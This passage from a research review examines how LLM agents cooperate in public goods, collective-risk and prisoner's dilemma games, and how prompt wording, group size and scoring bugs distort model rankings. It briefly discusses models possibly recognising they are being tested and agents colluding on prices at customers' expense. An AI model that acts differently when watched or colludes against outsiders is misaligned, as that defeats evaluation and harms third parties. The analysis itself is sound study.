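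In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the group cooperates, and each defector receives 1 more unit whether or not the group reaches that threshold. The average payoff is highest, at 2.5 units, when exactly half cooperate.

In the common-pool game, players harvest a shared stock. If all show restraint, they take half the stock, it grows back completely, and each player earns 2 per round. If all defect, they take everything in the first round and earn nothing afterwards. A lone defector takes twice as much as each of the others. By the growth formula, this leaves the next round's stock at 84 per cent of capacity in a group of four and 99 per cent in a group of 64, so the damage is harder to notice in a large group.

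### Behavioural fingerprints

Willis and colleagues compared the programs by running each one through every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a short four-player game and recording how often it cooperated at each point. These rates form the program's fingerprint. In the first version, nearly two thirds of the variation between fingerprints lay along a single dimension, which roughly corresponded to how often a program cooperated overall.

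The instruction affected some models much more than others. In the public goods game, the average collective and exploitative programs were 1.6 standard deviations apart for Gemini and 1.4 for Claude, but only 0.1 for Mistral, which wrote much the same programs either way.

The revision used four words for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for collective. Nearly every word led the models to write programs closer to those for the other words in its group. The exception was "collective", which in the common-pool game led all three models to write programs closer to the selfish ones. The first version used no other word for the collective attitude, which may be why Willis and colleagues found this game the hardest to steer.

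In the revision, selfish programs almost always defected in the last round, consistent with backward induction. Of the three models, Gemini had the most cooperative selfish programs and the least cooperative collective programs.

### Welfare as the selfish share grows

Willis and colleagues next formed groups from a single model's programs, varied the number of exploitative ones, and averaged the results of 200 games for each mixture. In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of Claude's exploitative programs earned the minimum. Groups made up entirely of DeepSeek's exploitative programs did well because those programs still cooperated. Gemini and GPT groups needed a majority of collective programs before they earned more than fully exploitative groups.

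GPT-5 Mini failed badly in the collective-risk game once groups had 16 or more members. Some of its programs assumed that players would take turns cooperating, for example with even-numbered players cooperating in even rounds, and defected when others missed their turn. The prompt had ruled out such schedules. In the common-pool game, every model did worse as groups grew. Only Claude's programs reached the maximum at every size, which they did when all of them were collective.

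Willis and colleagues conclude that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes when agents put their own gain first. But the comparison partly measures how well a model follows instructions. Mistral's exploitative groups could look better only because Mistral hardly changed its programs when asked to exploit others. Llama and Mistral also failed to code some of their strategies, so the programs that played were probably simpler than the strategies they had described.

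### Cultural evolution

The last analysis models users who switch to whatever seems to work. Each user has a model and an instruction, which makes six types in the revision. Users compare payoffs and are more likely to copy another user the more that user's payoff exceeds their own, much as in Pires and colleagues' simulations. They also have a 0.25 per cent chance of switching at random. Willis and colleagues ran this process 100 times for 2,000 generations each. No model rewrites its programs during a run, so mutation bias cannot affect the result.

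The table shows the runs in which agents played 16 games per generation. Runs with four games per generation gave almost the same results. Welfare ranges from 0 per cent (the lowest possible average payoff) to 100 per cent (the highest).

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 10% | 63% | 4% |
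| Collective risk | 19% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 54% | 20% | 90% | 14% |

In the public goods game, welfare on this scale equals the share of moves that are cooperative. A cooperation rate of 4 per cent in a population that is 10 per cent collective means that even the collective programs mostly defected. The 23 per cent in the collective-risk game is slightly below the 24 per cent that a group scores when nobody cooperates. That score is above zero because the lowest possible payoff occurs when 31 of 64 players cooperate and miss the threshold by one.

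Without selection, the collective share should stay near half, because three of the six types are collective. In the public goods game with groups of 64, the share was 23 per cent under weak selection and 4 per cent under strong selection, which suggests that selection caused the decline.

Programs labelled selfish don't always behave selfishly. Under strong selection in the common-pool game with groups of four, welfare reached 94 per cent even though only 12 per cent of the population was collective. Gemini's selfish type had taken over most of the population, but its programs took little enough to preserve the stock.

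#### Why larger groups do worse

The programs that Willis and colleagues print as typical of GPT-5.4 Mini help explain the effect of group size. The collective program contributes in the first round and then whenever at least half of the group contributed in the previous round. The selfish program defects for the first two rounds, then contributes if at least half of the others have contributed steadily, and defects in the last round. The following totals for a group of four are calculated from these two programs.

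| Collective programs in the group | Total for each collective player | Total for each selfish player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 37 | 40 |
| 3 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 40 | – |

Selfish players always earn more than collective players in the same group. But if exactly one of the other three players is collective, a user earns 37 by choosing the collective program and 20.5 by choosing the selfish one, because a second collective program keeps cooperation going. When half of the population is collective, a user is in this situation 38 per cent of the time.

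In a group of 64, a user's choice is decisive only if exactly 31 of the other 63 players are collective. That happens about 10 per cent of the time when half of the population is collective, and practically never when a quarter is. In a group of four, the chance is still 42 per cent when a quarter of the population is collective.

Small groups also vary more in their make-up. Some consist almost entirely of collective players by chance, and their high payoffs attract imitators.

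Part of the effect comes from the rules. The pool always doubles, so a contributor gets back half of its unit in a group of four and about 3 per cent in a group of 64. An experimenter could keep this return constant by raising the multiplier with group size, but then the benefit to the group would also grow.

#### Which model wins

The first version used a different copying rule, with 10 per cent mutation and at most 200 generations. In groups of 64, Claude's exploitative type was the most common at the end of at least 98 of 100 runs in every game. In the revision, GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish type made up 66 per cent of the population in the public goods game and 79 per cent in the collective-risk game, while Claude's selfish type made up 6 per cent in both. The revision also changed the models, the wording and the information given to players. Welfare fell as group size increased in both versions,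 so that result is better supported than any ranking of the models.

### What a fixed program leaves out

A program can respond to other players only in ways that the model that wrote it planned for. A model playing round by round might abandon a rota that has failed, whereas GPT-5 Mini's programs kept punishing everyone until the game ended. Players also cannot talk to each other, which rules out gossip and contracts. In the revision, they see only how many others cooperated, so they cannot build reputations or punish a particular free rider.

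An advantage of fixed programs is that users can inspect them before use. Willis and colleagues argue that many real agents will work in a similar way, because users will give general directions and won't want to approve every move. But nobody has shown that a model's programs cooperate as much as the model does when it chooses each move itself. A researcher could test this in groups of four by replacing one program with the model that wrote it and leaving the other three unchanged.

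The models wrote selfish programs because they were prompted to, so the results show what happens when users request selfishness, not how often models choose it unprompted.

### The same method in pairs

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced the repeated prisoner's dilemma method that Zúñiga Bolívar later ran on newer models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and GPT-4o turned all of them into programs. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the story involved academic researchers sharing their findings, but complied when the story was set in commercial engineering instead.

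Aggressive programs scored poorly in these pairs. With the plainest prompt, Claude's aggressive programs earned 1.42 points per round against its cooperative ones, which earned 2.99 against each other. In populations of 12 that started with equal numbers of each attitude, the aggressive attitude took over in 4 per cent of simulations for Claude and 14 per cent for GPT-4o.

For the four newer models, Zúñiga Bolívar found rates between 2 and 27 per cent, depending on the model and prompt. Aggression did much better when it started with eight of the twelve places and one action in ten went wrong at random, taking over in 52 to 77 per cent of simulations. The expected figure if payoffs made no difference was 67 per cent.

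GPT-5.4 Mini was tested in both lines of work. With the plainest prompt, its aggressive attitude took over in only 2 per cent of the paired simulations that started with equal numbers, yet its selfish type dominated groups of 64. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the method of selection explains this kind of discrepancy. The number of players per game is another likely reason. Retaliating in a pair hurts only the partner who defected, but withholding from a public good can lead other cooperators to withhold too.

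### Groups seeded with committed cooperators

If cooperation in a group collapses because too few members start it, an experimenter could add players that always cooperate. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, using 108 sessions of a ten-player public goods game. Each session included zero, one or two scripted players that contributed everything they had in every round. The rest were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The pool was tripled and split equally, so players got back 0.3 tokens for each token they contributed.

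Without scripted cooperators, contributions typically started at about 55 per cent of a player's wealth. In the baseline condition of the statistical analysis, they fell by about 3 percentage points per round. One scripted cooperator almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1 point per round. Showing every player's contribution by name, instead of only the group average, helped about as much as adding one cooperator.

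#### Whether the others had changed

Hu and colleagues asked each agent to predict the others' average contribution before choosing its own. With two committed cooperators present, agents underestimated the others by 5 percentage points more than in groups without any. They also gave 4 points less relative to their own predictions. Hu and colleagues interpret the second result as moral hazard, with agents taking advantage of the safety the committed cooperators provide.

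Arithmetic can explain much of this. Suppose the eight ordinary agents all give 59 per cent. Each faces seven others who give 59 per cent and two who give everything, so it gives 9 points less than the others' average of 68 per cent, even though nobody is exploiting anyone. The two reported effects also add up to 9 points. In any group with scripted full contributors, the two gaps must add up to a negative number on average unless everyone gives everything. The reported effects therefore do not show that the agents became less willing to cooperate.

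Hu and colleagues' other test is more informative. In round 11, each agent played a single round with what the prompt called nine new strangers, and kept only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. DeepSeek agents gave about 4 of their 10 tokens, Gemini agents gave much more, and GPT-4.1 agents gave very little. Having played with committed cooperators made no significant difference overall. GPT-4.1 agents did give more after games with two committed cooperators and public contributions, but that result comes from six sessions of one combination out of many.

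The committed cooperators therefore seem to have changed how agents behaved in that group without giving them a lasting habit of contributing. But the test removed several things that support cooperation at once, including the familiar group, most of the agents' memory and any future rounds. A person who contributes because others do might also stop under those conditions. To find out whether the other agents would continue for their own reasons, an experimenter could make the scripted cooperators defect halfway through a long game and see whether the rest keep contributing to one another.

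### Similarity and self-play

Aside from rewards and reputation, similarity may lead copies of one model to cooperate. If two players are likely to reach the same decision, a player who decides to cooperate has some evidence that the other will too.

Kundu and colleagues tested how models use this idea by telling them in the prompt how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0 to 100 per cent. They used the one-shot prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, in which each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If the other player makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects, the average payoff is 2s for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating has the higher average payoff when s is above one half.

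Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because a player's choice is evidence about what similar players will do. Causal decision theorists reject it because one player's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 80 per cent similarity, where it cooperated 70 per cent of the time, and it never cooperated at 100 per cent similarity. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level. Kundu and colleagues drew only ten answers for each decision, so small differences between levels mean little.

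The effect was weaker with three players. In a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, Claude never cooperated, and DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42 per cent of the time. Only Gemini still cooperated at high rates from 60 per cent similarity upwards. In theory, this kind of cooperation can survive in larger groups. If each other player does the same with probability s, contributing one unit returns α(1 + (n − 1)s)/n to the contributor, where α is the multiplier and n is the group size. This return must exceed 1 for the contributor to gain. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, where α is 2, the required similarity would be 33 per cent in groups of four and 49 per cent in groups of 64.

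#### Why self-play can flatter a model

Copies of one model are about as similar as agents can be. If the prompt reveals that the agents are copies, or the model guesses it, six of Kundu and colleagues' models might cooperate fully in a test and still defect against a stranger. Even if the agents know nothing about each other, copies often respond in the same way, so a generous model may never meet a free rider. Tewolde and colleagues' replicator dynamics partly address this problem, because each model's success depends on how it does against other models as well as itself.

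Models may also treat strangers as more similar than they are. Kundu and colleagues measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions. These similarity scores were low, and the models earned an average of 1.02 points, close to the average under universal defection. The average was 1.62 when the models instead read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves.

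Telling a model that it faces itself can lower cooperation. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3-235B, in a 20-round public goods game. They told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name, although its partner was always the other model in the pair. When both players were instructed to put the common good first, telling them that they faced themselves lowered contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points out of 10. When both were instructed to maximise their own payoff, the results table shows a rise of 2.0 to 3.3 points, but the text describes a fall.

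Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and stopped asking for reasoning. Most of the differences shrank to less than a point. When instructed to be selfish, GPT-4o and Claude still gave slightly more to a supposed copy of themselves, but Llama and Qwen gave slightly less.

Self-play may therefore overstate or understate how much a model cooperates with strangers, and the error may differ between models. To separate the causes, researchers could pair a model with a copy of itself and with a different model, and describe each partner as a copy in some games and as a stranger in others. If only the description changes, any difference in cooperation would come from what the model believes about its partner, and if only the partner changes, it would come from how the partners play.

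## Ranking 25 models, and how wording changes the ranking

Models are hard to rank by a single score because their partners and prompts can change how much they cooperate. Affonso's ranking, the largest so far, covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, with 51,906 trials that cost $1,950. Ten of the games measure cooperation, and most of them last ten rounds. The prompt gives the number of rounds and all earlier moves, and it labels the actions with neutral letters such as J and F.

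The table gives overall cooperation rates for 14 of the models, and their rates in rounds just after the partner had cooperated or defected.

| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
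| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso describes the gap between the highest and lowest scores as a 48-fold divergence. The ratio is so large mainly because the lowest score is close to zero, and without GPT-5 Nano it would be 11-fold. But the models differ far more in cooperation than in games that only require coordination, where all 25 scored between 0.62 and 0.85.

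### Ten games in one score

One of the paper's figures labels the score a prisoner's dilemma rate, but the score combines results from four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games and three other games. Affonso defines cooperation as the share of rounds in which a model chose the cooperative action. The cooperative action is clear in a prisoner's dilemma, but less so in a public goods game where players contribute anything from 0 to 10 tokens. In another game, players decide whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60 per cent of them go. Neither going nor staying home is the cooperative choice, because the best choice depends on how many others go.

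Even in the prisoner's dilemma, more cooperation is not always better for the pair. In the version that Affonso calls harsh, two cooperators get 3 points each, while a lone defector gets 7 and its partner 0. Two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 points each per round, more than if they always cooperated, but their cooperation score would be 50 per cent.

### Stronger models met friendlier partners

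Affonso tested 16 mostly cheaper models against each other, copies of themselves and scripted partners. The nine more expensive models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only scripted partners, with one trial per pairing. Most of the 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma keep cooperating with a player who always cooperates.

This complicates comparisons between the two groups. After the first round, Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5's, and Opus cooperated 31 percentage points more often than Haiku. If both had faced partners that cooperated half the time, and had responded at the rates in the table, the gap would have been 12 points. This correction may be too large, since a cooperative model also leads its partners to cooperate more. Affonso interprets the gap as a sign that Anthropic's more capable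 models cooperate more, but part of it probably comes from the choice of partners. GPT-5 Nano's last place does not depend on its partners, because it almost never cooperated even with those that had just done so.

Affonso also concludes that a model's developer is the best predictor of how much it cooperates. In the published rates, the developer explains about 40 per cent of the variance between models. With 25 models and seven developers, chance alone would produce 25 per cent on average, so the evidence is modest. The four Claude models at the top of the ranking contribute much of the pattern, and they played only with scripted partners.

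### Generation and size

According to Affonso, cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over four generations, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. The OpenAI figures compare GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which is in a smaller size class.

Small models still show a decline when compared within the same class. The Mini models fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o) to 38.5 (GPT-4.1) and 6.3 (GPT-5), a factor of eight, and the Nano models fell from 15.1 (GPT-4.1) to 1.5 (GPT-5), a factor of ten. Both declines are smaller than the factor of 33 between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. OpenAI's larger models show no steady trend, with 53.7 per cent for GPT-4.1, 23.0 for GPT-5.3 and 48.4 for GPT-5.4.

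The defection rate rises from about 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 94 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, so it less than doubles. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from the first to the second would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's.

The rise in cooperation across Google's models is more convincing because all the models in that comparison are Flash models. Newer Google models are not always more cooperative, though, since cooperation fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in about 60 trials each.

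### The last round and the one-shot game

Cooperation rates are high in this ranking, whereas current models nearly always defected in *CoopEval*'s one-shot games. Most of the difference comes from repetition, which also raised cooperation in *CoopEval*. The last of Affonso's ten rounds is the closest match to a one-shot game, since players have no later round in which to reward or punish each other's choices.

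Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, and GPT-4.1 fell from 47 to 1.5 per cent. This fits the *CoopEval* results. The Claude models fit less well, as Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated in 32 per cent of last rounds and Opus 4.6 in 57 per cent.

Affonso suggests that these Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not reason backwards from the end. A third possibility is that they keep following a simple rule. Opus 4.6 usually did what its partner had done in the previous round, and its cooperation hardly changed between rounds 9 and 10. A one-shot game has no previous round to copy. *CoopEval* also told models to maximise their own points, which can lower cooperation by itself.

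### The same dilemma told as a story

Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the model's personality, but did not do so at scale. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested dilemmas presented as stories. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each with the structure of a simple two-player game. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

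Each of the 15 models played both sides once. Seven of them also appear in Affonso's ranking, and their results differ greatly between the two studies:

| Model | Cooperation in ten repeated games | Best joint outcome in prisoner's dilemma stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 84% |
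| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 49% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order. Besides wording, possible reasons for the difference are that the stories are one-shot games and that each model played against itself.

Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the same stories to isolate the effect of wording. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken (a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players), equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points, and choices that maximise the players' total payoff fell by 10.6 points. These choices fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction. Adding the numbers would therefore change the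 models' ranking as well as their average.

Cobben and colleagues then removed the stories from the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, leaving only the payoffs. The models played the equilibrium, which is to defect, 91 per cent of the time. With the stories, both players had cooperated in 47 per cent of cases.

Both versions had the same payoffs, but the stakes arguably differed, because a model that chooses to limit autonomous weapons may be concerned about civilians, who do not appear in the two states' payoffs. A model can sensibly defect when given only numbers and cooperate in the story, so the difference need not be a framing error. Neither version alone shows how cooperative a model is in general.

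The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. In four models, appeals to maximising payoff were 27 percentage points more common when the joint outcome was poor, and appeals to total welfare were 21 points more common when it was good. These comparisons pool models with very different cooperation rates, so they may partly reflect differences between the models rather than the effect of reasoning on cooperation.

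### The same persona as prose, list or table

A prompt can also change behaviour without adding any stakes. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had four models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs for each condition. All agents had the same persona, a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. Only the layout of the persona description changed, from a short paragraph to a bulleted list or a table.

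Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 per cent of the time with the paragraph, 23 per cent with the list and 97 per cent with the table. The difference of 75 percentage points between paragraph and list is larger than the range of Affonso's ranking. Compared with the paragraph, the list lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by 78 points and the table lowered it by 14. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation fell by about 36 points with either, and DeepSeek V3.2's fell by 1 with the list and 8 with the table.

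The three versions also differ in wording. The list gives the instruction to "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, whereas the paragraph ends with a milder phrase about staying competitive. This difference can't explain GPT-5.2's behaviour, because the table contains the same instruction as the list. Unreadable answers may have contributed, because the program counted any answer it could not read after one retry as a defection. A layout that produced more unreadable answers would therefore make a model look less cooperative.

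#### Moral wording, risk and memory

Ye and colleagues next kept the paragraph and changed how the prompt described the game. In a moralised version, the choices were to cooperate fairly or to exploit the other person for personal gain. GPT-5.2's cooperation rose by 19 points compared with the standard wording. Gemini's fell by 9 points, which could be due to chance, and the other models changed little.

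Even the large effect on GPT-5.2 is uncertain. If moral wording added 19 points, cooperation under the standard wording was at most 81 per cent. But the same model with the same paragraph cooperated 98 per cent of the time in the test of layouts. Chance or some other detail of the set-up therefore made a difference of at least 17 points, almost as much as the moral wording did.

Another version described cooperating as "safer but vulnerable" and defecting as riskier. That description is false, because a cooperator can score 0 in a round and a defector always scores at least 1. No model's cooperation changed by more than 8 points, and the largest statistically significant change was a fall of 7 points for DeepSeek. Any effect could come from the false description as well as the mention of risk.

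The format of the agents' memory mattered less. Earlier rounds appeared as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest statistically significant difference was 6 points, for GPT-5.2. Gemini's cooperation changed by up to 14 points, but the changes were too irregular to rule out chance.

#### Whether interaction amplifies the differences

Small differences between agents could grow as the agents react to each other. To test this, Ye and colleagues compared games between two copies of a model with games against four scripted partners. One script always cooperated, one always defected, one played tit-for-tat and one chose at random. The table shows how much the layout changed cooperation, in percentage points, regardless of direction.

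| Model | Paragraph or list, scripted partners | Paragraph or list, two copies | Paragraph or table, scripted partners | Paragraph or table, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | 59 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | 43 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Interaction amplified the effect of the list in three models, but reduced the effect of the table in two of those models. For the wording of the game and the format of the memory, Ye and colleagues mostly found that interaction reduced the effect or made no clear difference. Interaction therefore does not consistently magnify small changes.

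The two kinds of game also seem to differ in more than the partner. With a partner that always cooperates, a player earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. The same team's earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph. It must therefore have cooperated in every round with the paragraph and defected in every round, including the first, with the table. But two copies with the table cooperated 97 per cent of the time, so they must usually have cooperated in the first round, before either had seen the other's move. Unless the set-up changed between the papers, the two kinds of game must have used different prompts. One known difference is that the history refers to an "opponent" in the scripted games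 and to the "other agent" in games between copies.

In the earlier paper, Ye and colleagues argue that a claim about simulated societies should be no stronger than the checks behind it. The most useful check on a ranking of models would be to repeat the ranking under several reasonable wordings and report how often each pair of models changes places. The repeats should also vary the language of the prompt, since Affonso cites earlier work showing that models' cooperation depends on linguistic and cultural context.

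### A prompt that favours contributing

Some prompts favour one action without misstating the rules. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) used a public goods game with ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens a round to a pool that was multiplied by five. The agents read in their prompt that when contributions are high, the group earns more and "everyone ends up better off" than when everyone keeps their tokens.

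This is true, since each agent earns 100 tokens if all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. But an agent that keeps its tokens while the other nine contribute everything earns 110. An agent can work this out from the payoff formula in the prompt, but the prompt states only the argument for contributing in words. It also asks agents to consider how their choice affects later rounds. Together, these sentences encourage agents to contribute, so contributions may partly reflect how readily the model follows that encouragement.

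The nudge matters less for Ilami and Heydari's own question, which was how much agents should see of one another's past contributions, because all their groups had the same rules and the same nudge. Judging by the group earnings they report, agents contributed about 66 per cent of their tokens when they saw only the group total, and 29 per cent when they saw what every other agent had contributed. The difference is informative, although neither figure measures how willing the model is to contribute without encouragement.

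### Games that models recognise

Neutral labels do not hide a game that appears in models' training text. Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma pays 5, 3, 1 or 0 points, the usual textbook numbers. His paper prints replies from three models to a prompt that calls the actions J and F, and all three replies use the words "cooperate" or "defect". These models apparently recognised the game, and may have repeated text about it from their training data.

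Researchers could test whether familiarity with the payoffs affects how a model plays by adding 4 points to every outcome. The payoffs would then be unfamiliar, but every comparison between actions would stay the same, so if familiarity has no effect, the model's play should not change.

A model may also behave differently if it realises it is being tested. Cobben and colleagues used another model to look for signs of this in the reasoning of ten models, and it found them in 0.34 per cent of cases, with no model above 2 per cent. This suggests the models rarely discussed being tested, but a model could suspect a test without writing it down. The check also covered realistic stories, so it does not show how often models recognise a bare payoff table as a test.

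### What a high score means

As in the donor game, you cannot tell from the overall score whether a model rewards cooperation or cooperates regardless. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same score in Affonso's ranking, at 37 and 36 per cent. But after a partner had defected, R1 still cooperated 23 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects gains 4 extra points whenever its partner cooperates. At these rates, it would gain about 8 extra points from R1 over the nine rounds after the first, and almost none from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user who wants an agent that is hard to exploit would learn more from how often a model cooperates after its partner cooperates or defects than from its overall score.

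Cooperation between players can also harm people outside the game. Two shops that can each keep prices high or undercut the other face a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Affonso cites experiments in which simple learning algorithms arrived at collusive prices without being programmed to. A high score in his games therefore doesn't show whether a model would be a reliable business partner or would willingly join a cartel.

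The score also doesn't measure a single trait. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 20 per cent of the time, but in games where players entrust money to a partner, its trust score of 0.59 was slightly above the average for Anthropic's models. It also did well in Cobben and colleagues' stories.

Affonso writes that these dispositions determine the outcome of every economic interaction the models take part in, but he acknowledges that nobody has tested whether they carry over to natural-language dealings with real stakes. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* is one of the few attempts to relate game scores to practical work. A direct test for negotiating agents would have models play the games and then bargain over real purchases, with some counterparts that keep their promises and some that break them. Useful scores should predict which models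 reach good agreements with the reliable counterparts without losing money to the others.

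## Scoring errors in a published benchmark, and a worked design for comparing two models

A program that misreads a model's replies can distort a ranking as badly as an unlucky choice of wording. In March 2026, Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun released a benchmark that compared seven models in strategic games. They later checked it against the raw replies and found that errors in their own software had produced several of the main results. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) lists the corrections. The data cover 1,855 games of five kinds. None is a donor game, but each of the errors below could easily occur in one.

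### Empty replies recorded as moves

The program limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. Models that reason before answering often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The program then filled in a default move, which in the repeated prisoner's dilemma was to defect.

Kimi K2 Thinking returned nothing in 78 per cent of its prisoner's dilemma rounds. Its recorded cooperation fell from 77 to 5 per cent over 15 rounds, which the first release described as well-timed strategic defection. Among readable replies from all seven models, cooperation averaged about 90 per cent or more throughout. In an auction, the default recorded for unusable answers happened to be the bid that theory recommends, so Kimi K2 appeared to bid perfectly in the 89 per cent of rounds where it gave no usable answer.

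The defaults also changed the scores of models that had answered properly. Counting opponents' missing answers as defections lowered these models' prisoner's dilemma ratings by 116 to 144 points on a chess-style scale.

In a donor game, the same error would turn an unreadable reply into a donation of zero. Suppose agents give 50 per cent in round 1 and then copy the share that the recipient last gave, and the program fails to read one reply in ten. The recorded average is 45 per cent in round 1, 40.5 in round 2 and 14 in round 12. Cooperation would appear to collapse, although every agent tried to match the recipient's last gift. Excluding the unreadable replies afterwards would not fix the data, because agents had already copied the false zeros. The remaining gifts in round 12 would still average only 16 per cent.

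Other defaults make a model look better than it is. In one of the games in *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena where models play each other, the program replaces an invalid action with "cooperate". Both defaults matter mainly because some models fail more often than others. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a test on Chinese chess, models with a restricted view of the game lost from 0.3 to 94 per cent of their games through an invalid or missing move, depending on the model.

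### A target taken from a different game

Another game in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's benchmark tests bluffing. Each player privately draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims to hold that number or a higher one. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points. A player who challenges a claim gains 4 points if it was a bluff and loses 2 if it was true.

According to the first release, players who draw 3 or less should bluff 34 per cent of the time, and the models came within 4 per cent of this target. But the target came from a set of payoffs that the program never used. With the real payoffs, a challenger breaks even when the chance p that a claim is a bluff satisfies

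4p − 2(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 1/3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun then computed, players who draw a 1 claim 5 or 6 equally often, players who draw a 2 claim 3 or 4 equally often, and everyone else is honest. Claims of 6 therefore come from all the players who drew a 6 and half of those who drew a 1, so a third of them are bluffs, as required. Among players who draw 1, 2 or 3, two thirds bluff.

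The recorded bluffing rate had drifted to 34 per cent by the last two rounds, largely because the program counted empty replies as honest claims. Of the readable replies in those rounds, 52 per cent were bluffs. Because the incorrect rate happened to agree with an incorrect target, both looked right.

A donor-game paper could make the same mistake by calculating with b = 5 and c = 1 while its program only doubles each gift. Cooperation would seem to require a 20 per cent chance of another round, when it requires 50 per cent. At a 30 per cent chance, models that sensibly refused to give would appear to be missing a benefit from cooperating.

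Experimenters can catch this by running scripted players through the finished program and checking the payoffs against hand calculations. For their collective-risk game, Huynh and colleagues also had a program try all 59,049 sequences of moves open to one player, which confirmed the best responses they had worked out.

### A last round that nobody had announced

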